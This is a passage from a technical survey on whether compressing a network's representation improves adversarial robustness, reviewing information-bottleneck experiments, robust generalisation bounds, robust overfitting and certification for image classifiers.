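If compression causes robustness, then training a network to compress its inputs should make it more robust. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, tried this with finite networks. Their encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 256 numbers and then draws Z at random from these normal distributions, which keeps I(X;Z) finite. The training loss is

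classification loss + β × average KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

where r(z) is one fixed normal distribution. The average divergence is never smaller than I(X;Z), so a low value guarantees that the representation keeps little information. A larger β means more compression here, the reverse of the convention in the original information bottleneck.

The method lowered test error on MNIST from 1.38% to 1.13%. As β increased, the spread of each image's representation grew relative to the distances between images. Alemi and colleagues argued that small, idiosyncratic perturbations do not easily pass through such a noisy bottleneck. A larger Σ has this effect in the formula for the divergence. They reported that their networks were significantly more robust to adversarial attacks than deterministic ones.

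These experiments test whether compression helps, not whether the input-compression bound predicts robustness. The best networks kept somewhere between 10 and 100 bits, according to the upper estimate. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bound reaches 90 percentage points at about 16.6 bits, so it would be vacuous for most of that range. Yet the networks classified almost 99% of test images correctly.

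#### The conditional entropy bottleneck

A later variant replaces the single distribution r(z) with one for each class. The penalty then limits I(X;Z|Y), the information beyond the label, which also appears in the repaired bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) reports 97.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a strongly compressed network and 97.06% for a less compressed one. The strongly compressed network also resisted attacks better than a network given adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a network on attacked images.

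The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small FGSM steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. According to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), robustness to attack rose with compression on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, compression also improved accuracy on images with common corruptions and on unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.

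PGD searches for images that a network misclassifies by following the gradient of the loss. If the loss is flat or very jagged around an image, PGD may fail to find a misclassified image even though one lies nearby. This is called gradient obfuscation, and it makes a network look more robust than it is. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* tried to rule it out with transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one network and apply it to another. The compressed network resisted these even better. But a perturbation computed on one network may not be the most harmful one for another, so the test does not rule out obfuscation.

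#### Stronger attacks

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiments with stronger attacks. (Alemi co-authored both this study and the 2016 one.) On MNIST, compressed networks again did much better than ordinary ones under FGSM. But with ε = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier should get more than about 10% right. The compressed networks scored higher, which meant FGSM was not finding the most harmful perturbations. Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with ε = 0.2 from many random starting points, and accuracy fell to zero.

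On CIFAR-10, some ordinary networks with no defence had higher accuracy under a standard 20-step PGD attack than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network. A combination of stronger attacks reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to zero. The compressed networks were over 90% accurate on clean images, but their results under attack varied widely with the random seed, and the best scored 15.8%.

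Korshunova and colleagues conclude that information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that earlier results had probably overestimated their effect. They leave open whether compression helps a little, since some compressed networks on CIFAR-10 remained significantly better than the ordinary ones.

Another test used a small problem in which compression should help. The label is +1 or −1, and each input has two numbers. The first always has the same sign as the label and lies within 10 of zero. The second matches the label's sign only 90% of the time and lies within 1 of zero. An ideal bottleneck would keep just one bit, the sign of the first number. An attacker who can move each number by 1 would then succeed only when the first number is within 1 of zero, which happens 10% of the time. But the trained bottleneck also relied on the second number, and an attack on that number alone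 greatly reduced its accuracy.

Korshunova and colleagues do not know why training failed to find the ideal solution, but suggest that the random training method or the approximate objective may be the cause. They also point out that the objective does not penalise mistakes on perturbed inputs, so the network can place its decision boundary close to the data. They cite an argument from a related dispute about autoencoders that such objectives cannot control what an encoder does with inputs unlike the training data. This lack of control also explains the example of the pixel that is black in every image.

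### Sensitivity and the robust gap

Measures of sensitivity can appear to predict the opposite of what the mechanism suggests. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. They varied eight settings, including architecture, batch size, extra data and early stopping. They attacked the images with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, and compared measures calculated on the training set with the robust gap, which is the error on attacked test images minus the error on attacked training images.

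| Measure | τ with the robust gap |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 |
| Path norm | 0.35 |
| Local Lipschitzness (how much the output can change near an image) | −0.23 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 |
| Divergence between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 |
| Average loss on attacked training images | −0.78 |

The three sensitivity measures in the middle of the table all correlate negatively with the robust gap, so the more sensitive networks tended to have smaller gaps. The divergence between clean and attacked outputs closely resembles the local formula derived above, so this result might seem to refute the mechanism.

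Much of it probably comes from the definition of the gap. A very sensitive network, like classifier B in the opening example, can have a small robust gap because it also does badly on perturbed training images. Galloway and colleagues use clean training images, so such a network would have a large robust gap in their experiments.

A further analysis by Kim and colleagues partly supports this explanation. When they compared only networks with a similar average loss on attacked training images, the correlation for the divergence between outputs shrank from −0.45 to −0.09, and the one for local Lipschitzness from −0.23 to −0.11. The correlation for the size of the input gradient was still −0.35, so the definition of the gap does not explain everything. The input gradient correlation also persisted among more than 100 publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

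Kim and colleagues found that local Lipschitzness predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the robust gap. They warn that no measure was reliable across all settings. For example, when only the number of attack steps used in training changed, the size of the input gradient had an average τ of −0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.78. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites these results as evidence that a reliable measure is hard to find, but it also cites studies in which penalising the input gradient improved robustness. The two findings are compatible if the penalty reduces error on attacked training images even more than on attacked test images, because robust error then falls while the gap grows.

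Kim and colleagues did not estimate I(X;Z), so their study offers no direct comparison with the input-compression bound. It does show that anyone who extends the bound to finite networks should report robust error as well as the robust gap.

### Compressible weights can make networks easier to attack

Networks that are easy to compress may be less robust than others. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) study networks in which a few neurons or a few directions account for most of the total size of the weights in each layer. Engineers like such networks because they can remove the rest with little loss in performance. But if the total size stays the same, concentrating it makes the layer more sensitive to changes along the directions that remain.

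An invented example shows the effect and what happens to the information. A layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches the input along 100 perpendicular directions, and their squares sum to 100 in every case. The inputs are independent and normal with variance 1, and each output has added noise of variance 1, which keeps the information finite.

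| Non-zero singular values | I(X;Z) | Typical output shift, random change of length 1 | Largest output shift, change of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of size 1 | 50 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of size 5 | 9.4 bits | 1 | 5 |
| 1 of size 10 | 3.3 bits | 1 | 10 |

Concentrating the weights reduces the information from 50 bits to 3.3, which would greatly improve the input-compression bound. Random changes to the input still move the output by the same typical amount, but an attacker who knows the sensitive direction can now move it ten times as far. A network can therefore keep less information about its input and be more vulnerable to attack. This cannot happen in quite the same way in the two-class networks of Galloway and colleagues, whose output is a single number, but it can happen in the hidden layers of finite networks.

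For a two-class task, Barsbey and colleagues prove a bound of the form

loss under attack ≤ clean loss + δ × L × (size of the final layer's weights)

where δ is the size of the attack and L limits how much the encoder can stretch a perturbation. L increases as the weights become more concentrated. In a network with two hidden layers whose rank (the number of non-zero singular values) they varied, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured difference between attacked and clean loss. Unlike the robust gaps above, this difference does not compare training and test data.

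To separate the effect of concentration from that of the weights' overall size, they trained a network on MNIST with a penalty that favours a few large singular values, and rescaled the weights to the same total size at every step. With a stronger penalty, the network was easier to prune but much less accurate under attack. The attacks lined up with the dominant directions and changed the representation more, relative to its size, as the explanation predicts.

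They found the same decline in robustness in larger networks, including ResNet18 and a vision transformer. It also appeared in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after they fine-tuned it with a penalty favouring sparse weights. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but compressible ones were still less robust than the others. When they trained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and reused it for CIFAR-10, the weakness carried over.

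Another experiment supports the idea that the problem lies in a few shared directions. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many images. Concentrating the weights made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, whereas making all the weights larger increased vulnerability only to ordinary attacks.

Earlier studies conflict. Barsbey and colleagues cite several in which sparse or compressible networks were more robust, and others in which the effect depended on the degree of compression or the type of attack. A 2025 study they cite found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness but too much reverses the effect. Their own results concern pruning and low-rank weights, so they do not apply directly to quantised networks like those in the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. Barsbey and colleagues suggest combining moderate pruning with quantisation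 to preserve robustness. They also made pruned networks more accurate under attack by removing a different share of each layer and by preventing a few neurons from becoming much stronger than the other important ones.

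## Why a bound on generalisation is not a bound on robustness

A generalisation bound limits the average error on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Robust error depends on how a classifier f behaves near those inputs, often at points that the distribution practically never produces. For perturbations of size up to ε, it is

robust error = P( some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y )

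In the earlier odd-and-even task, the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. A classifier could give the right answer for every whole number and the wrong one for every number in between, calling 7 odd but 7.01 even. Its training error, test error and generalisation gap would all be zero, but changing any input by 0.01 would cause a mistake, so its robust error would be 100%. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial examples are compatible with ordinary generalisation as long as their total probability is small.

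The finite-class bound has a robust version. For a given classifier, an attacker either can or cannot fool it on each example, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. The result limits the difference between robust error on the training set and on new data. It does not guarantee low robust error on new data if robust error on the training set is high, as it is for the odd-and-even classifier.

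A perturbed input can also land in a cluster that ordinary inputs almost never reach. Such clusters add almost nothing to I(X;Z), so the input-compression bound barely reflects them, even though robust error depends on their labels.

### Mutual information ignores distance

The following argument is not taken from a published paper. Mutual information depends on how well one variable identifies another, and not on how far apart their values are. If T is an invertible transformation of the input, anyone who knows T(X) also knows X, so

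I(T(X);Z) = I(X;Z)

Classifiers A and B from the opening example show what this means for robustness. Suppose A's input is a single number x, equally likely to be +1 or −1. A's representation is Z = x, and its prediction is the sign of Z. Now divide every input by four and multiply the classifier's weight by four. The result is B, whose representation is 4 × (x/4), which is still x. With 1,000 training examples, the two compare as follows:

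| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from each input to the boundary | 1 | 0.25 |
| I(X;Z) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Input-compression bound | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Generalisation gap | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Error under an attack of size 0.3 | 5% | 100% |

Dividing the inputs by a large enough number raises the robust error to 100% for an attack of any fixed size. This rescaling need not change I(X;Z), the clean training error or the number of examples, so a bound on robust error that used only these three quantities could never be lower than 100%.

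The same difference in robustness can arise within a single dataset, which answers the objection that rescaling changes the units, so that an attack of size 0.3 is no longer the same attack. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x and x/4. A classifier that uses only the first number is as robust as A, and one that uses only the second is as fragile as B. Both have the representation x for every input in the data, so their information, errors and bounds are identical.

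The argument shows that low information does not guarantee robustness, but the two can still be correlated. In the infinite-width experiments, the pixel scale and training procedure were fixed, and under those conditions high information and steep responses can occur together.

A guarantee of robustness must include a quantity that depends on how far the input moves. For a linear classifier with weights w, changing each input number by up to ε shifts the output by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose ‖w‖₁ is 1 for classifier A and 4 for classifier B. At ε = 0.3, the output can shift by up to 0.3 for A and 1.2 for B. Both classifiers output +1 or −1 on the original inputs, so a shift must exceed 1 to reverse the sign and change the prediction, which can happen only for B.

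An information measure can also reflect distance if it includes perturbed inputs. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions. One of its measures is the mutual information between a model's actions with and without an attack. The paper proves an upper limit on capability and robustness combined. This limit describes a trade-off between the two, and does not bound how much robustness falls from training data to new data.

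### Robust learning can need more examples

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of d numbers:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, and the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one training example (x₁, y₁) is enough for ordinary accuracy. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights w = y₁x₁ has an error of at most 1%.

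Now let an attacker change each number by up to ε. For θ drawn from a normal distribution and σ proportional to d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, or nearly 50%, if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≤ c ε²√d / log d

where c is a constant. A classifier that always gives the same answer also has a robust error of 50%. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging yx over a constant times ε²√d examples (or a single example, if that comes to less than one) reduces the robust error to 1%, so the two results agree except for the logarithm.

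The attack works because the weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a new clean input, the effects of this noise largely cancel out. An attacker can instead push each number in the harmful direction for its weight, so that all the effects add up. The following values are normal approximations for the averaging classifier, with σ² = 0.4√d and ε = 0.25:

| Input dimensions | Clean error, 1 example | Robust error, 1 example | Examples needed for 1% robust error |
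|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 75% | 6 |
| 1 million | 0.6% | almost 100% | 26 |
| 100 million | 0.6% | almost 100% | 193 |

After one example, a bound on ordinary error could therefore be valid and tight while an attacker fools the classifier almost every time.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data and the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every input number is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each number to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any attack with ε below 1, and robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. They take this as evidence that robustness is unusually easy to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white.

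#### The extra term for linear classifiers

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compare whole classes of classifiers. Write R for the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most W. If an attacker can change each input number by up to ε, the complexity becomes R′, where

max( R, cεW√(d/n) ) ≤ R′ ≤ R + εW√(d/n)

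for some constant c between 0 and 1. Robust test loss is then at most robust training loss plus a multiple of the complexity of the attacked losses, which R′ limits, and a confidence term.

The dimension d enters because ε√d is the length of the largest perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, each pixel value can change by up to about 3% of its range, but the whole perturbation can have length 1.74. The factor √d disappears if the limit W applies to ‖w‖₁ instead of the length of w. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) covers other kinds of attack. According to its theorem, which Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) restate in *Bridging the Gap*, √d also disappears if the attack is limited by its total length.

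Yin and colleagues prove that a term proportional to ε√(d/n) also appears for ReLU networks when the only limit is on how far the layers together can stretch an input. In their MNIST experiments, the robust gap grew with input dimension and a penalty on ‖w‖₁ could reduce it, which agrees with the theory for linear classifiers. But the lower bounds on complexity describe the worst case over a whole class, so a particular trained network can have a much smaller robust gap.

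### PAC-Bayes bounds on robust error

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, replace the worst perturbation with random ones. Their averaged risk is the probability that a classifier gets an example wrong after one perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution. Their averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of several such perturbations causes an error. Drawing more perturbations brings this risk closer to robust error, but neither risk can exceed it:

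averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ robust error

An upper bound on either risk is therefore not an upper bound on robust error. Robust error exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between randomly perturbed and worst-case examples. Calculating that distance requires knowing the worst perturbations, which is also what makes robust error hard to calculate.

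The bounds can be informative for small problems. Viallard and colleagues trained weighted votes of decision trees to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They drew 100 perturbations per image by attacking an earlier version of the vote and adding a little random noise to the result. For a vote trained on perturbed images, the averaged risk was 2.1%, with a bound of 6.5%, and the averaged-max risk was 2.5%, with a bound of 14.3%. Error under an ordinary PGD attack was 2.8%, which is below both bounds, though the theorems do not guarantee that it will be. They had already used about 7,000 other images to construct the trees and the prior, as in the data-dependent bounds of Lotfi and colleagues.

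For deep networks, *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) derives a bound on the true robust error. On VGG networks, its values were far too large to be useful:

| Dataset | Ordinary gap | Earlier bound on the ordinary gap | Robust gap | New bound on the robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
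| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The earlier bound on the ordinary gap was already enormous, so robustness is not the main reason these bounds are vacuous. Later work has tried other approaches. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to analyse successive stages of adversarial training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Mustafa and colleagues that, judging by its title, gives non-vacuous bounds on adversarial risk for networks with random weights.

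### The size needed for a smooth fit

A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. A small L limits how much an attack of a given size can change the output. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that a model must be very large to fit noisy data while keeping L small.

They make three assumptions:

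- The labels contain random noise with variance σ² above zero.
- The model has p parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

With high probability, every function in the class whose average squared training error is below σ² by at least η then has

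L ≥ about (η/σ) √(nd/p)

Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, although roughly n are enough to fit the data.

The proof resembles the finite-class argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels of +1 or −1 with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). By the union bound, the probability that any of N such functions fits them is at most N times this bound. A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L². For a model with p parameters, log N is about p.

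The same bound applies to a compressed network with a K-bit description, with K in place of p, so a highly compressed network that fits the noise in its labels must have a large L. A compressed network that does not fit the noise can still be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can improve the trade-off between size and smoothness only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

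Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. If the effective dimension of the images is 15 to 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it predicts at least 10 to 100 billion, whereas the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call this discussion highly speculative, since neither the effective dimension nor the noise level is known.

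In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the isoperimetry assumption. They show that for any distribution on a bounded space, L must be at least of order √(n/p). It must also be at least of order n^(1/d), however large the model is. The second bound is weak for images. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 examples and d = 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is only about 1.01.

The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, not robust error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between the three as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for squared loss. If R̂ is the clean training loss and an attack can move an input by up to ρ, they prove that

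robust gap ≥ σ² − ( √R̂ + Lρ )²

where the robust gap compares perturbed test inputs with perturbed training inputs. With σ² = 0.04, a perfect fit to the training data and Lρ = 0.1, the robust gap is at least 0.03. But with no attack at all, the same formula gives an ordinary gap of at least 0.04. The guaranteed gap therefore comes from fitting noise, and the attack only lowers the guarantee. A larger L lowers it further, because a steep function can also do badly on perturbed training inputs.

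### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling or levels off when training continues after a network has fitted its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust error on the test set rose after a certain point, even as robust error on the training set kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

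The table compares the point in training with the lowest robust test error with the average over the last five passes through the data. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets:

| Dataset | Robust error, lowest | Robust error, final | Clean error at the lowest point | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
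| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean error improved slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points. Anyone who chose between the two networks by clean test error, or by a bound that tracked it perfectly, would pick the less robust one. On ImageNet, both errors rose, although the final values varied widely.

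Stopping training early avoids most of the damage from overfitting. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop, and reached a robust error of 46.9% with a smaller network, compared with 46.7% at the best point in its training. Early stopping also made basic adversarial training about as good as newer methods. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, used on their own, did no better than early stopping. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, did clearly better, with a robust error of 40.2%. Wider networks had lower robust error but still overfitted.

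Bubeck and Sellke connect this result to their law, which applies only once training error falls below the noise level. Stopping training before then avoids the need for a huge model. Their explanation is plausible but does not show that label noise causes robust overfitting.

Robust overfitting remains an open problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Studies it cites attribute the problem to sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds less robust overfitting with perturbations of 2/255 than with larger ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) claims to eliminate it with a "non-zero-sum" form of adversarial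 training, in which the attacker and the training algorithm optimise different objectives. The evidence for this claim comes from the paper's own evaluation of the method.

Another approach is to use more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to networks trained on each synthetic CIFAR-10 image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises research of this kind as showing that robustness improves with model and dataset size but levels off near 90% accuracy. This is partly because even people can no longer recognise the original class in some attacked images.

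### Certificates for single inputs

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a given size can change a classifier's answer on a particular input. Exact methods use logical solvers or integer programming. Rice and colleagues note that certification does not always scale to large convolutional networks.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal structure. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Suppose that in a two-class task this class has probability p under the noise. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within a distance of

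σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is 1.16. Ford and colleagues used this formula as an approximation for deep networks, but for a smoothed classifier it is a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a given p. In practice p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

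A certificate requires no assumption about where the input came from, but it applies only to that input, and the certified answer may be wrong. A generalisation bound covers new inputs on average but not the points around them. Held-out data let us combine the two guarantees. Suppose a smoothed classifier gives correct answers, certified to a distance of 0.5, for 70% of 2,000 held-out images. By Hoeffding's inequality, its robust error on new images at that distance is at most 32.7%, with 95% confidence (setting aside the small chance that a certificate is wrong).

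### Deriving generalisation from robustness

There is also a line of theory in which robustness implies generalisation. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start by dividing all possible labelled examples into K cells, without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if its trained model has nearly the same loss on a training example as on any other example in the same cell. If the difference is at most t and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

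gap ≤ t + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

The term t accounts for differences within cells, and the square-root term accounts for the difference between the share of training examples in each cell and the cell's true probability. With 100 cells and 10,000 examples, the square-root term is 12 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Like the input-compression bound, this formula depends on K, the number of groups into which the inputs fall. Dividing a high-dimensional space into small cells makes K extremely large. Splitting the range of each MNIST pixel in two already gives 2^784 cells, which makes the bound vacuous. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes such bounds as generally not tight. In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), Kawaguchi and colleagues reduced the dependence on K with a bound that uses the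 training sample and the single trained model. In their simulations on common datasets, the new bound was exponentially better than the original.

A small generalisation gap does not imply robustness. Robustness is one way to get a small gap, but a model can also have one because it comes from a small class of models, or because its mistakes lie where data almost never occur, as with the odd-and-even classifier that fails between whole numbers. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm.

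Xu and Mannor's definition can guarantee robustness to attack only if the cells reflect distance. For example, if one cell contains the whole numbers and another contains all other numbers, the odd-and-even classifier is always right in the first cell and always wrong in the second, so it satisfies the definition with t = 0. To guarantee robustness to attack, each training example would have to share a cell with every point an attacker can reach from it.

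A partial converse does exist. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* reports that Xu and Mannor proved a weak form of robustness to be necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the number of examples tends to infinity. This weak form compares the average loss on the training sample with that on typical fresh samples of the same size, so an adversarial input that the distribution almost never produces does not affect the comparison.
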